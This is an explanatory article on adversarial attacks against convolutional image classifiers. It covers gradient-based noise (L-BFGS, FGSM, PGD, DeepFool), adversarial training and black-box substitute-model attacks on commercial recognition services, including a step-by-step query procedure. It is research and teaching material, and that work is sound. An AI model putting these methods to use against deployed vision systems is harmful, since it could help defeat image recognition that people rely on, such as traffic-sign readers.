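# Adversarial attacks on convolutional image classifiers: from invisible noise to visible patches

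## How a convolutional classifier can be attacked, and what an attacker needs

An adversarial attack on an image classifier is a deliberate change to an image, or to an object in front of a camera, that makes the classifier output a wrong label while people still recognise what the picture shows. Research on such attacks against deep neural networks began in 2013 with noise too faint to see. By the end of 2017, researchers had developed the adversarial patch, a printed pattern that can work without being on the object itself. Most of the early targets were convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which slide small learned filters over an image and combine the responses into a score for each possible label. CNNs dominated computer vision from about 2012 to 2020, after which another design, the transformer, took over, according to the Stanford lecture *Image Classification with CNNs* (Li, Adeli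 and colleagues, 2025).

### From pixel values to a label

A computer stores a colour picture as a three-dimensional array of whole numbers from 0 to 255, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel (Maji, 2026, *Image Classification, Nearest Neighbor and Linear Classifiers*). A picture of 32 by 32 pixels, a small size common in research, holds 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. The classifier turns these numbers into one label from a fixed list.

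Li and colleagues illustrate the first step with a filter that covers 5 by 5 pixels in all three colours and so consists of 75 numbers, called weights. The network places the filter over one corner of the picture, multiplies each weight by the value beneath it, and adds up the 75 products and a constant. The sum is large where the picture resembles the pattern in the filter. Moving the filter across all positions gives a grid of 28 by 28 sums. A layer with six filters produces six such grids, which the next layer treats as a new picture with six channels. First-layer filters usually come to respond to edges and colour contrasts, and deeper ones to larger structures such as eyes or letters. Course notes hosted by UMBC (the University of Maryland, Baltimore County) explain that simpler operations between the convolutions set negative sums to zero and shrink the grids. A last layer combines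 what remains into one score per class.

The scores can be any numbers, positive or negative. A formula called softmax converts them into values that behave like probabilities. In an example from a lecture by Krishna and Pratt (2026), a picture of a cat gets a score of 3.2 for "cat" and scores of 5.1 and −1.7 for two wrong classes. Softmax raises the constant *e* to the power of each score, which gives 24.5, 164.0 and 0.18, then divides each result by the total, which gives 0.13, 0.87 and 0.00. The label is the class with the highest value, so this classifier mislabels the cat with 87% "confidence". This does not mean that the classifier is right 87% of the time when it gives such a value.

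A loss is a number that measures how bad the output is for a given label. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability for that label. For the cat above it is −ln 0.13, or about 2.04, and at a probability of 0.99 it would be 0.01. Cross-entropy changes even when the probability only shifts from 0.87 to 0.86, so both trainers and attackers can use it to measure progress long before the label changes. A count of mistakes doesn't show which small adjustments help because, according to lecture slides from UC Berkeley, most of them leave the label unchanged.

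### The gradient as a set of directions

Stanford's *Convolutional Neural Networks for Visual Recognition* describes a CNN as a single differentiable function from raw pixels to class scores. Differentiable means that one can calculate how sensitive the output is to a small change in each input. The gradient is the list of these sensitivities.

The idea is easier to see in a classifier without convolution. An example in lecture slides from Georgia Tech sorts an image of four grey pixels into one of three classes, with one weight for each combination of pixel and class. The last row of the table below shows the dog weights minus the cat weights.

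| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Constant | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 56 | 231 | 24 | 2 | | |
| Cat weights | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 1.1 | −96.8 |
| Dog weights | 1.5 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 0.0 | 3.2 | 437.9 |
| Ship weights | 0.0 | 0.25 | 0.2 | −0.3 | −1.2 | 60.75 |
| Dog minus cat | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 | −2.0 | 2.1 | 534.7 |

The classifier chooses dog, which scores 534.7 more than cat. The last row shows that an attacker who wants the label "cat" can reduce this lead by darkening pixels 1, 2 and 3, whose weights favour dog, and brightening pixel 4, whose weight favours cat. Changing every pixel by one grey level in these directions cuts the lead by 1.3 + 1.8 + 2.0 + 2.0 = 7.1.

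In a CNN no pixel has a fixed weight of this kind, because its effect depends on the rest of the picture. An algorithm called backpropagation instead calculates how sensitive the loss is to each input value, working backwards from the loss through the layers and multiplying the local effects. These sensitivities form the gradient. Li and colleagues note that the gradient with respect to an input always has the same shape as the input, so for a picture of 32 by 32 pixels the attacker gets 3,072 numbers, one for each colour value. The sign of each number shows whether to raise or lower that value, and the size shows how much it matters. The gradient is reliable only near the current picture, so many attacks change the picture slightly, recompute the gradient and repeat.

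Training uses the same machinery on different quantities. The trainer holds the pictures fixed and changes the weights *W* so that the loss *L* falls over many examples. The attacker holds the weights fixed and changes one picture *x*. With *y* for the correct label, *t* for a wrong label of the attacker's choice and *η* for a small step size, the basic moves are:

- training: $W \leftarrow W - \eta\,\nabla_W L(x, y)$
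- attack towards any error: $x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\nabla_x L(x, y)$
- attack towards label *t*: $x \leftarrow x - \eta\,\nabla_x L(x, t)$

*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) uses "undoing training" to describe an attack that aims for any wrong label. The attack increases the loss that training reduces, but it doesn't change the model, which classifies every unaltered picture as before.

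### What counts as success

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that a model misclassifies it while people still see the original content. The change is called a perturbation. Some definitions also require the altered image to be within a small distance of the original, which allows faint noise but excludes a bright sticker. Wiyatno and colleagues relax that condition for visible but inconspicuous changes, which a person may notice without becoming suspicious, such as an odd pattern on the frame of a pair of glasses.

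An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a label chosen in advance. An untargeted attack's success rate can therefore include errors that may do little harm. For example, ImageNet, a standard collection whose usual task has 1,000 classes, includes both Siberian huskies and Alaskan malamutes, and an attack that makes the classifier confuse these two sled dogs counts as a success. A targeted attack's success rate depends on the target, because some wrong labels are easier to produce than others. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, therefore report three cases: a target drawn at random, the easiest wrong class and the hardest.

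The type of model also matters. A classifier gives the whole image one label, while a detector draws a box around each object it finds and labels each box. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) considers detectors harder to attack because the attacker has to defeat the classification in many boxes of different sizes at once. A successful attack on a classifier is therefore weak evidence that a car or surveillance camera running a detector could be fooled.

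### Measuring the change

Researchers mostly use three measures of how much an altered image differs from the original. L0 counts the pixels that differ. L2 is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences. L-infinity is the largest difference at any single pixel value. An attack under an L-infinity limit can change every pixel as long as no value changes by more than a set maximum, epsilon (ε). Carlini and Wagner scale pixel values from 0 to 1, so an epsilon of 8 grey levels out of 255 becomes about 0.031 in their units.

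Three changes to the four-pixel image show how the measures come apart. The last column gives the resulting fall in dog's lead over cat.

| New image | Change | L0 | L2 | L-infinity | Fall in lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46, 221, 14, 12 | All pixels by 10 | 4 | 20 | 10 | 71 |
| 56, 231, 24, 22 | Pixel 4 by 20 | 1 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| 56, 231, 24, 255 | Pixel 4 to maximum | 1 | 253 | 253 | 506 |

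The changes in the upper two rows have the same L2 size, but the one spread over all four pixels has more effect because every weight contributes. Setting pixel 4 to its maximum nearly wipes out the lead while changing only a quarter of the image, but it exceeds any reasonable limit for a faint change. An attacker can thus make a small change to every pixel, as faint noise does, or a large change in one spot, as a visible pattern does.

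Carlini and Wagner concede that none of these distances perfectly measures what people perceive as similar. L0, as *Feature Squeezing* (2017) points out, counts the changed pixels but ignores how much each one changed. All three distances also compare two image files, but a sticker on a road sign has no fixed L2 size because it fills more pixels as the camera approaches. For physical attacks, the share of the object or picture that the pattern covers is usually more informative.

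### Four requirements

An attack can work in a laboratory and still be useless to anyone outside it. Whether it is practical depends on four requirements.

| Requirement | Heavy burden | Light burden |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the model | Structure and all weights | No access before the attack |
| Advance knowledge of the image or scene | The exact image file | Nothing about the scene |
| Control over the pixels or the object | Every pixel | One small area away from the main object |
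| Survival through a camera | Many distances, angles and kinds of light | No camera involved |

To compute a gradient by backpropagation, an attacker needs the model's structure and weights, and an attack with that access is called white-box. NIST calls this a very strong assumption but defends it as a way to test against the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker has only the model's answers, or nothing at all. A service that returns a confidence for every class reveals far more than one that returns only a label. Attackers without the weights can compute an adversarial example on a model of their own and hope that it also fools the target, an effect known as transfer. Papers classify transfer differently. *FRAME* (2025), a framework for assessing such threats, counts it among black-box methods, whereas *The Outline of Deception* (2025), on attacks against traffic signs, calls it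 "gray-box", a term that NIST applies to partial knowledge of the target. It is therefore safer to compare attacks by the access the attacker had than by the label a paper uses.

An attacker who computes noise for a CNN in advance also needs the image in advance. The four-pixel classifier does not require this, because its weights give the same directions for every picture. A CNN's gradient depends on the particular picture, so noise computed for one photograph may do nothing to the next. Having the image beforehand is easy when it is a file on the attacker's own disk, but very difficult when it is a view that a passing car will record next week. *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) lists what an attacker in the street may not know: the lighting, the camera angle, the type of classifier and the other items in the scene.

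Digital and physical attacks differ in what the attacker must control. A digital attack edits the image file that the model receives. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) objects that such access is difficult to get in the real world, which is a fair point about a camera wired to a computer inside a vehicle. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, describes a threat model in which someone intercepts the camera's data before the operating system processes them, but an intruder with that much access could presumably replace the whole picture. The objection doesn't apply where people upload their own images to a website, because the attacker then controls every pixel and can realistically use faint noise.

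A physical attack alters something that a camera then photographs. *The Outline of Deception* divides the process into four steps: computing the perturbation, manufacturing it, capturing it with a camera and attacking the model with the captured image. Manufacture and capture can both ruin the perturbation. *Adversarial Attacks on Event-Based Pedestrian Detectors* (2025) says a physical perturbation must withstand changes in lighting, viewing angle and distance, and NIST adds the limitations of the camera. Noise that depends on exact values at exact pixels seems fragile under these conditions. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving* (2025) calls pixel-wise perturbations infeasible for physical attacks, a claim that experiments with printed photographs had already tested in 2016.

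### Three places for a change

The perturbation can cover the whole image, lie on the main object, or sit in another part of the scene. A mask expresses the choice in mathematical form. It is a grid *m* of zeros and ones, as large as the image, with ones at the pixels that the attack may change. With *x* for the original image and *p* for the attacker's pattern, the altered image is

$$x' = (1 - m) \odot x + m \odot p,$$

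where ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. Where the mask is zero the original remains, and where it is one the pattern takes its place. For faint noise over the whole image the mask is one everywhere and *p* stays within epsilon of *x*. For a visible pattern the ones fill a small region, and *p* may take any colour there.

The access an attacker needs depends on where the change is made. To add noise to the whole image, the attacker needs the file, or at least a print of the complete altered picture to hold up to the camera. To change the main object, such as by putting glasses on a face or stickers on a sign, the attacker needs access to that object. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving* calls these attacks invasive, because the attacker has to approach the target and modify its appearance. A pattern elsewhere in the scene only has to be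 within the camera's view.

The word "patch" can mean a pattern in either of the last two places. The same paper uses it for a pattern stuck to the surface of the target object, while the patch of Brown and colleagues may lie anywhere in the classifier's field of view, including on the object. A pattern placed at random on a photograph will sometimes cover part of the main object, and a wrong label could then come partly from the covering. To isolate the effect of the pattern, an experimenter has to keep the object uncovered.

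## The first invisible noise, 2013 and 2014

The earliest attacks on deep image classifiers required the network's weights, the exact image file and control over every pixel. They were purely digital, so the noise did not have to remain effective when photographed.

### The smallest change that gives a chosen label

People who build image classifiers tend to assume that two pictures which look the same will get the same label. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, tested this by searching for the nearest picture to a given photograph that a network labels differently. They called the results "adversarial examples". For an image *x* with pixel values between 0 and 1, a wrong label *t* and a perturbation *r*, the problem is

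$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to } f(x+r)=t \ \text{ and } \ 0 \le x_i + r_i \le 1 .$$

Here *f* is the label that the network gives, and the last condition keeps every pixel within the range of a real image.

Since the condition *f(x + r) = t* gives no gradient to follow, Szegedy and colleagues replaced it with the loss *L* for the label *t*, and added a charge for the size of the perturbation:

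$$\text{minimise } c\,|r| + L(x+r,\,t) \quad \text{subject to } 0 \le x_i + r_i \le 1 .$$

The constant *c* sets the price of changing the image. At a very high price the best solution is to change nothing, and the picture keeps its old label. At a price near zero the label changes easily, but the perturbation can be larger than necessary. The attacker solves the problem for several values of *c* and keeps the smallest perturbation that still gives *t*. (The paper speaks of finding the minimum *c*. In the formula as printed a higher *c* means a smaller perturbation, so the search should really end at the highest value that works.)

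For each value of *c* they used box-constrained L-BFGS, a standard optimisation method that keeps every pixel inside the permitted range. It uses the gradients from its last few steps to estimate how the slope is changing, so it can choose better steps than plain gradient descent. A neural network's loss has many valleys, so the result is an approximation and a smaller perturbation may exist. If the loss had a single valley, the penalty method would find the exact minimum.

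The best-known results are for AlexNet, an eight-layer CNN that sorts ImageNet photographs. The paper shows photographs that AlexNet labelled correctly, each beside an altered copy that it labelled "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 examples, which the authors say they chose at random, was 0.006508. If they used the same measure as in their other experiments, the root mean square of the pixel differences, this is about 1.7 grey levels out of 255. They had to magnify the differences tenfold to make them visible in print. The method also worked for every image they tried on their other networks. Some of the altered images also fooled networks with different weights, and later attacks on online services relied on this effect.

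To see how such a faint change could have such a large effect, they calculated a limit on how much each AlexNet layer can magnify the difference between two inputs. The limit is 2.75 for the first layer and between 3.12 and 11 for the others. The product of all eight limits is about 790,000, leaving aside the layers that only normalise contrast. A small enough product would have ruled out adversarial examples, but a large one doesn't prove that they exist, because the limits are only upper bounds.

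Biggio, Corona and colleagues also followed a classifier's gradient in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first released in 2013), and pulled the input back whenever it had moved too far from the original. Their main target was software that detects malicious PDF files. With full knowledge of a linear detector, they could almost always evade it by adding 5 to 10 keywords to a file. They also altered an image of a handwritten "3" until a linear classifier took it for a "7". They limited the total change to 5,000 grey levels, enough to turn about 20 pixels from black to white, so the change was visible. Attacks on spam filters are older still. According to *Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of the field, researchers were already proposing countermeasures before 2010. Szegedy and colleagues added the finding that changes people could hardly see made the best image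 classifiers of the day fail.

### Why stronger random noise does less harm

Szegedy and colleagues found that random noise confused their networks much less than adversarial noise did. They tested this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in 28 by 28 grey pixels. One of their small networks, which was not convolutional, made no errors on its training digits, but adversarial noise with an average size of 0.058 made it misclassify all of them. Random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors, and random noise of size 0.3, about five times as strong as the adversarial noise, caused 5%. Random noise of size 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet a classifier still got 51% of them right.

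They tentatively proposed that adversarial examples lie in tiny "pockets" among the possible images. A random change would almost never land in a pocket, but every picture would have one nearby, just as every real number has a rational number near it. They suspected that the pockets arise because deep networks are highly nonlinear.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued almost the opposite, that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. They start from a linear classifier, like the one in the four-pixel example. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for ImageNet networks, has 150,528 values. Suppose every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01 and the attacker may change each value by one grey level, or 1/255.

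If each change has the same sign as its weight, every product is positive and the score rises by

$$150{,}528 \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{1}{255} \approx 5.9 .$$

If the signs are random, most of the products cancel. The sum then typically grows with the square root of the number of inputs, which is about 388:

$$\sqrt{150{,}528} \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{1}{255} \approx 0.015 .$$

Random noise would have to be 388 times as strong to have the same typical effect, but a pixel value has only 256 levels. Softmax exponentiates the scores, so a rise of 5.9 multiplies the odds of one class against another by about 365, while a rise of 0.015 multiplies them by 1.015.

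If a classifier has *n* inputs and its weights have an average size of *m*, changing each input by the maximum amount ε, in the direction that matches the sign of its weight, shifts the score by ε*mn*. Raising ε makes the noise more visible, but a larger picture has a larger *n*, so the score shifts further with the same ε.

### The fast gradient sign method

The same reasoning gives an attack on a real network. Over a short distance, one can approximate the loss by a straight line. With *g* for the gradient of the loss with respect to the image,

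$$L(x+r,\,y) \approx L(x,\,y) + g_1 r_1 + g_2 r_2 + \dots + g_n r_n .$$

The attacker wants to make this as large as possible while keeping every *r*<sub>i</sub> between −ε and ε. Since each term depends on one pixel value only, the attacker can treat them separately. Where *g*<sub>i</sub> is positive the best choice is +ε, and where it is negative the best choice is −ε. The whole perturbation is therefore

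$$r = \varepsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\!\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big),$$

and the estimated rise in the loss is ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues called this the fast gradient sign method. It takes one run of backpropagation, where L-BFGS needs many. For a linear classifier with two classes it is exact, because the loss depends on a single weighted sum. For a deep network it is only as good as the straight-line approximation.

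Their demonstration on a photograph of a panda has become the standard illustration of the subject. GoogLeNet, a deep CNN, labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence. With noise of ε = 0.007 added, it labelled the picture "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. It labelled the pattern of signs alone "nematode", a kind of worm, with 8.2% confidence. An ε of 0.007 corresponds to one grey level on the scale GoogLeNet uses, the smallest change an ordinary image file can store. The attack was untargeted, meaning that its formula contains only the correct label and did not specify "gibbon" as the result.

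The paper's error rates come from stronger noise on simpler pictures. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, a shallow linear classifier misclassified 99.9% of the altered digits. A maxout network, a deep network made of piecewise linear units, misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A change of 0.25 is about 64 grey levels and easy to see. The paper's justification is that MNIST pixels are nearly all either ink or blank paper, so people can still read the digits. A convolutional maxout network misclassified 87.15% of altered images from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. These figures show that a single step is often enough to fool a network, but they do not measure how often noise as faint as the panda's succeeds.

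### Is linearity the cause?

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that the linear argument ignores the size of the original score. Small changes to more pixels can add up to a larger change in the score, but the score itself can grow at the same rate. They enlarged MNIST digits from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels, added a little random noise to both sets and trained a linear classifier on each. To make the classifiers misclassify 99% of the test digits, they needed an average change of about 0.16 per pixel at either size, although the larger images had 51 times as many pixels.

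The example with 150,528 inputs shows why the size of the score matters to this disagreement. Suppose that all pixel values are 0.5. If the signs of the weights are unrelated to the picture, the score is typically about 1.9, and a shift of 5.9 can easily reverse its sign. If the weights match the picture perfectly, the score is about 753, and the same shift does not change the classification. High dimension therefore makes a flip possible but does not guarantee it. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) states the general condition that a small perturbation can flip a linear classifier if the score is small compared with the size of the weights.

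Tanay and Griffin also constructed two classes of images for which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. In both classes the left half is random noise, while the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The classifier learns to ignore the left half. An attacker who follows its gradient turns the black half grey and then white, which produces an image that people would also put in the other class. Tanay and Griffin point out that on real digits, the perturbation that fools a linear classifier is plainly visible and looks roughly like an average 3 minus an average 7, whereas the noise that fools GoogLeNet is faint and looks meaningless. They therefore think a theory based on linear classifiers fails to explain why such noise fools deep networks.

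Their own explanation is geometrical. Real images fill only a thin region among all possible combinations of pixel values. A boundary between two classes can separate the images in that region very well and still be tilted so that it runs close beside the region. A small step in the right direction then crosses the boundary, but a random step is unlikely to go that way. In their experiments with linear classifiers, the tilt was strongest when training fitted the examples too closely, and a penalty on large weights reduced it. *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) lists another proposal, that networks rely on features that help predict the label but that a small change can destroy. These objections don't affect the fast gradient sign method as an attack, because it only needs the loss to be roughly linear over the short distance it covers.

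A theorem from February 2026 supports part of the linear view for convolutional networks. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) consider a network that sorts inputs into two classes by the sign of its output. They prove that, for any fixed input with values between −1 and 1, a single step along the gradient reverses the classification with a probability of at least 95%. If most of the input values are not close to zero, the length of the step is of the order of ‖*x*‖/√*d*, where *d* is the number of input values. For a picture with 150,528 values of 0.5, the length is 0.5, or about a third of a grey level per value, times a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. No attack could do substantially better against a random linear classifier.

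The proof rests on three facts about such networks, each of which holds with high probability:

- The output is at most some constant *a*, so the input is never far from the boundary in terms of score.
- The gradient has at least some constant length *C*, so that moving along it has a real effect.
- Within a distance of 2*a*/*C*, the gradient changes by at most *C*/3.

Moving that distance along the gradient therefore changes the output by at least (2*a*/*C*) × (2*C*/3) = 4*a*/3, which is more than enough to change its sign. The third fact means that the network is nearly linear near the input, as Goodfellow and colleagues supposed.

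The assumptions are restrictive, however. The weights are random, as they are before training, and "most" in the title refers to most random draws of the weights. The number of layers must stay constant as the input grows, and their widths cannot increase much from one layer to the next. The function applied between layers must be smooth. This excludes the usual choice, ReLU, which sets negative sums to zero, but allows its smooth variants. Daniely and Mehalel conjecture that the result extends to ReLU. The assumption of random weights is a bigger limitation, because training pushes the scores of familiar pictures away from the boundary, so the first of the three facts may no longer hold.

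### Several small steps instead of one

In a deep network a full step of size ε can overshoot or head in a poor direction, so the basic iterative method takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi\Big(x^{k} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\!\big(\nabla_x L(x^{k}, y)\big)\Big).$$

The step size α is smaller than ε, and if a step moves a pixel value more than ε from the original, the projection Π pulls it back to that limit. Suppose ε is 8 grey levels, α is 2 and a pixel starts at 100. Four upward steps take it to 108. A fifth would take it to 110, so the projection returns it to 108, but a later downward step can bring it to 106.

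Projected gradient descent, or PGD, uses the same update but usually starts from a random point within the limits instead of the original image. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues tested how much the starting point matters by running PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The runs ended at many different perturbations, but with very similar losses. They conjectured that no other attack relying only on gradients would find perturbations with much higher losses than PGD, though they couldn't exclude rare exceptions. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still calls PGD the standard benchmark attack for evaluating defences.

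PGD looks for the most damaging change within a fixed limit. DeepFool, by Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, returns to the earlier question of the smallest change that alters the label, but accepts any wrong label. With two classes and a linear score *f(x)* = *w·x* + *b*, the answer is the shortest straight line to the boundary:

$$r = -\frac{f(x)}{\|w\|_2^2}\, w .$$

With more classes, the algorithm calculates the distance to the boundary with each wrong class and takes the nearest. In the four-pixel classifier from the previous section, dog's lead over cat was 534.7 and its lead over ship was 377.15. Dividing each lead by the length of the corresponding difference in weights gives distances of 148.7 and 142.0, so DeepFool would aim for "ship". (Its formula has no counterpart to the box condition. In this example it would push three of the four pixels below zero,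 which no image file can store.)

For a deep network, DeepFool approximates the scores as linear around the current picture, moves the picture to the nearest boundary of this simplified classifier, and repeats until the network's label changes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report that fewer than three repetitions were usually enough. They then push the picture 2% further to make sure it crosses the boundary. The method isn't guaranteed to find the smallest change that alters the label.

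The table gives their average perturbation as a fraction of the L2 size of the image, with the time for one image in brackets. NIN, LeNet and CaffeNet are CNNs of the period.

| Network and pictures | DeepFool | Fast gradient sign | L-BFGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.030 (0.22 s) | 0.13 (0.05 s) | 0.039 (over 7 s) |
| NIN, CIFAR-10 | 0.023 (1.1 s) | 0.12 (0.18 s) | 0.024 (over 50 s) |
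| CaffeNet, ImageNet | 0.0027 (0.51 s) | 0.035 (0.05 s) | no figure |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.0019 (0.80 s) | 0.047 (0.08 s) | no figure |

DeepFool matched or beat L-BFGS in a fraction of the time. On GoogLeNet, its perturbations were about 25 times smaller in L2 distance than those of the fast gradient sign method. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the older method, which limits the largest change to any pixel, not the L2 distance. The researchers also gave it one ε for all images, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them, whereas DeepFool adjusts the size to each image. When they compared the largest change per pixel instead, on four smaller networks, DeepFool's perturbations were only about two to three times smaller.

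### Training on adversarial examples

The obvious defence is to include correctly labelled adversarial examples in the network's training data. Szegedy and colleagues tried this in 2013 with a small non-convolutional network for MNIST. Its error on ordinary test digits fell below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for a similar network trained without them. Generating the examples with L-BFGS was too slow for the approach to be practical on a larger scale.

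The fast gradient sign method reduced the computation needed for adversarial training. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on a loss that counted each original digit and its altered version equally, and they recomputed the altered versions as the network's weights changed. The error rate on adversarial digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same maximum size, adding +ε or −ε to each pixel, still gave an error rate of 86.2%. Random noise mostly cancels out in the score, so it seldom gives the network a harder example to learn from.

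The 17.9% was measured against the same one-step attack used in training. Mądry and colleagues found that such training can fail completely against a stronger attack. With a large ε, their networks learned to recognise the narrow range of patterns that the fast gradient sign method produces, and showed no resistance to PGD. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had already noticed that a few extra rounds of training on fast gradient sign examples could make a network easier to fool. They suspected that the perturbations were so large that some altered digits actually looked like a different digit.

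Mądry and colleagues described the goal as a contest between attacker and trainer:

$$\min_W \ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{r \in S} L(x+r,\,y)\Big].$$

*S* is the set of changes that the attacker may make, such as all those within ε. The inner part finds the worst of these changes for each picture, and the outer part finds the weights *W* that keep the average of these worst losses low. In practice, the trainer attacks each batch of pictures with PGD, then updates the weights on the attacked versions. With the seven PGD steps used for CIFAR-10, this takes seven extra gradient computations per batch. This training also requires a larger network. Small networks that could learn the ordinary task failed when trained against strong attacks and assigned every picture to the same class.

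On MNIST with ε = 0.3, their network still classified 89.3% of digits correctly under their strongest attack. CIFAR-10 was much harder. With ε = 8 grey levels, accuracy was 87.3% on unaltered pictures, 56.1% under the fast gradient sign method and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps. The same kind of network reached 95.2% on unaltered pictures after ordinary training, so making it resistant lowered that accuracy by 7.9 percentage points. These results date from 2017 and are no longer the best.

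Even a perfect solution would only protect against the changes in *S*. When Mądry and colleagues attacked their MNIST network with an ε slightly above the 0.3 used in training, its accuracy dropped sharply. A visible sticker is much further outside *S*, because it changes a few pixels by as much as their full range. A low loss for all faint changes therefore doesn't guarantee a low loss for a sticker.

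## Attacks on online classifiers whose weights are secret, 2016

L-BFGS, the fast gradient sign method and DeepFool all require the network's weights, but a company that sells image recognition over the internet keeps these on its own servers. Its customers send a picture and receive a label, sometimes with a confidence value. Researchers found two ways to attack such a service without the weights. An attacker can make images that fool a different network and rely on them to fool the service too, or can send the service a large number of pictures and use its answers to work out which changes help.

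### Early evidence of transfer

Szegedy and colleagues had already measured transfer in 2013 by computing adversarial digits for each of six MNIST classifiers, none of them convolutional, and giving them to the other five. The error rates ranged from 2% to 87.1%, and the highest was between two linear classifiers that differed only in how strongly training penalised large weights.

Some of these percentages overstate the effect because they include digits that the classifier gets wrong anyway. One of the linear classifiers misclassified 21.2% of its training digits without any noise, so its 22.7% error rate on one set of adversarial digits is little evidence of transfer. Two networks with hidden layers allow a cleaner comparison, because neither made errors on the unaltered training digits. Noise computed for the larger network caused a 20.3% error rate in the smaller one, and noise computed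 for the smaller caused a 6.6% error rate in the larger.

Szegedy and colleagues tested whether the networks shared a weakness because they shared training data. They split the 60,000 training digits into two halves and trained networks on each. Noise computed for a network trained on the first half caused an error rate of 5.9% in a network of the same design trained on the second half, compared with 2.4% for random noise of the same size. When they strengthened the noise from about 0.06 to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the error rate rose to 43%, while random noise of that size still caused only 2.7%. An attacker can therefore attack a network without its training data, but may need stronger noise.

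### Training a substitute

To use transfer, an attacker needs a network on which to compute the noise, and training one normally takes thousands of labelled pictures. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) used the target to label the pictures. The attacker sees only these labels, without confidence values, and doesn't know the target's design or training data.

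Their main target was a classifier at MetaMind, an online service that automatically trained deep networks on its customers' data. The researchers uploaded 50,000 MNIST digits and, after 36 hours, had access to a classifier with 94.97% accuracy whose structure and weights they could not see. They attacked it in these steps:

1. Collect a few pictures of the right kind. In one trial they used 150 digits from the MNIST test set, and in another 100 digits that they had drawn on a laptop trackpad.
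2. Choose a design for the substitute, such as a small CNN.
3. Send the pictures to the target and record its labels.
4. Train the substitute on the pictures and labels.
5. Make one new picture from each existing one, add the new pictures to the set, and return to step 3.

For step 5 they used the substitute's own gradient. If *F*<sub>y</sub> is the substitute's output for the label *y* that the target gave to picture *x*, the new picture is

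$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \lambda\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x F_y(x)\big),$$

with a step λ of 0.1. This moves the picture in a direction in which the substitute's output changes quickly, where another label from the target should help most to locate the boundaries between classes. Papernot and colleagues also tried querying the target with random noise, but substitutes trained that way failed to learn. Since every round doubles the set, six rounds turn 100 drawings into 100 × 2<sup>6</sup> = 6,400 labelled pictures.

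The finished substitutes were poor classifiers. The one that started from MNIST digits was 81.20% accurate, and the one that started from the drawings was 67.00% accurate. The attack could still work because it only required their decision boundaries to be roughly where the target's were. The researchers used each substitute to alter the 10,000 MNIST test digits with the fast gradient sign method at ε = 0.3, then submitted the altered images to MetaMind. Its classifier mislabeled 84.24% of the images made with the first substitute and 78.72% of those made with the second.

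The attack was untargeted, and its noise, at about 76 grey levels, was easy to see. As the noise got stronger, the classifier labelled more and more digits "4" or "8", whatever they showed.

Papernot and colleagues repeated the attack on a network they had trained on their own computer to recognise 43 types of German traffic sign. At the same ε, it misclassified 64% to 69% of the altered signs. The least accurate of the three substitutes, which started with 500 signs instead of 1,000, produced noise that transferred about as well as the others' or better. In a separate test on digits, with ε = 0.4, the misclassification rate was 61% to 76% for substitutes with convolutional layers and 43% to 54% for those without.

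The researchers then trained MNIST classifiers on Amazon's and Google's machine learning services and attacked both, again with ε = 0.3. The table gives the share of altered digits that each service misclassified. Logistic regression is a linear classifier followed by softmax.

| Queries | Substitute | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | Neural network | 87.44% | 84.50% |
| 800 | Logistic regression | 96.19% | 88.94% |
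| 2,000 | Neural network | 95.68% | 91.57% |
| 2,000 | Logistic regression | 95.83% | 97.72% |
| 6,400 | Neural network | 96.78% | 97.17% |
| 6,400 | Logistic regression | 96.43% | 92.05% |

The runs with 2,000 queries used a version of the method that needs fewer queries. Three ordinary rounds bring the set to 800 pictures. In each later round, the attacker makes one new picture from each of only 400 randomly chosen pictures, so three more rounds add 1,200 queries instead of 5,600. This version also reverses the sign of λ from time to time, because repeated steps in one direction push pixel values out of range.

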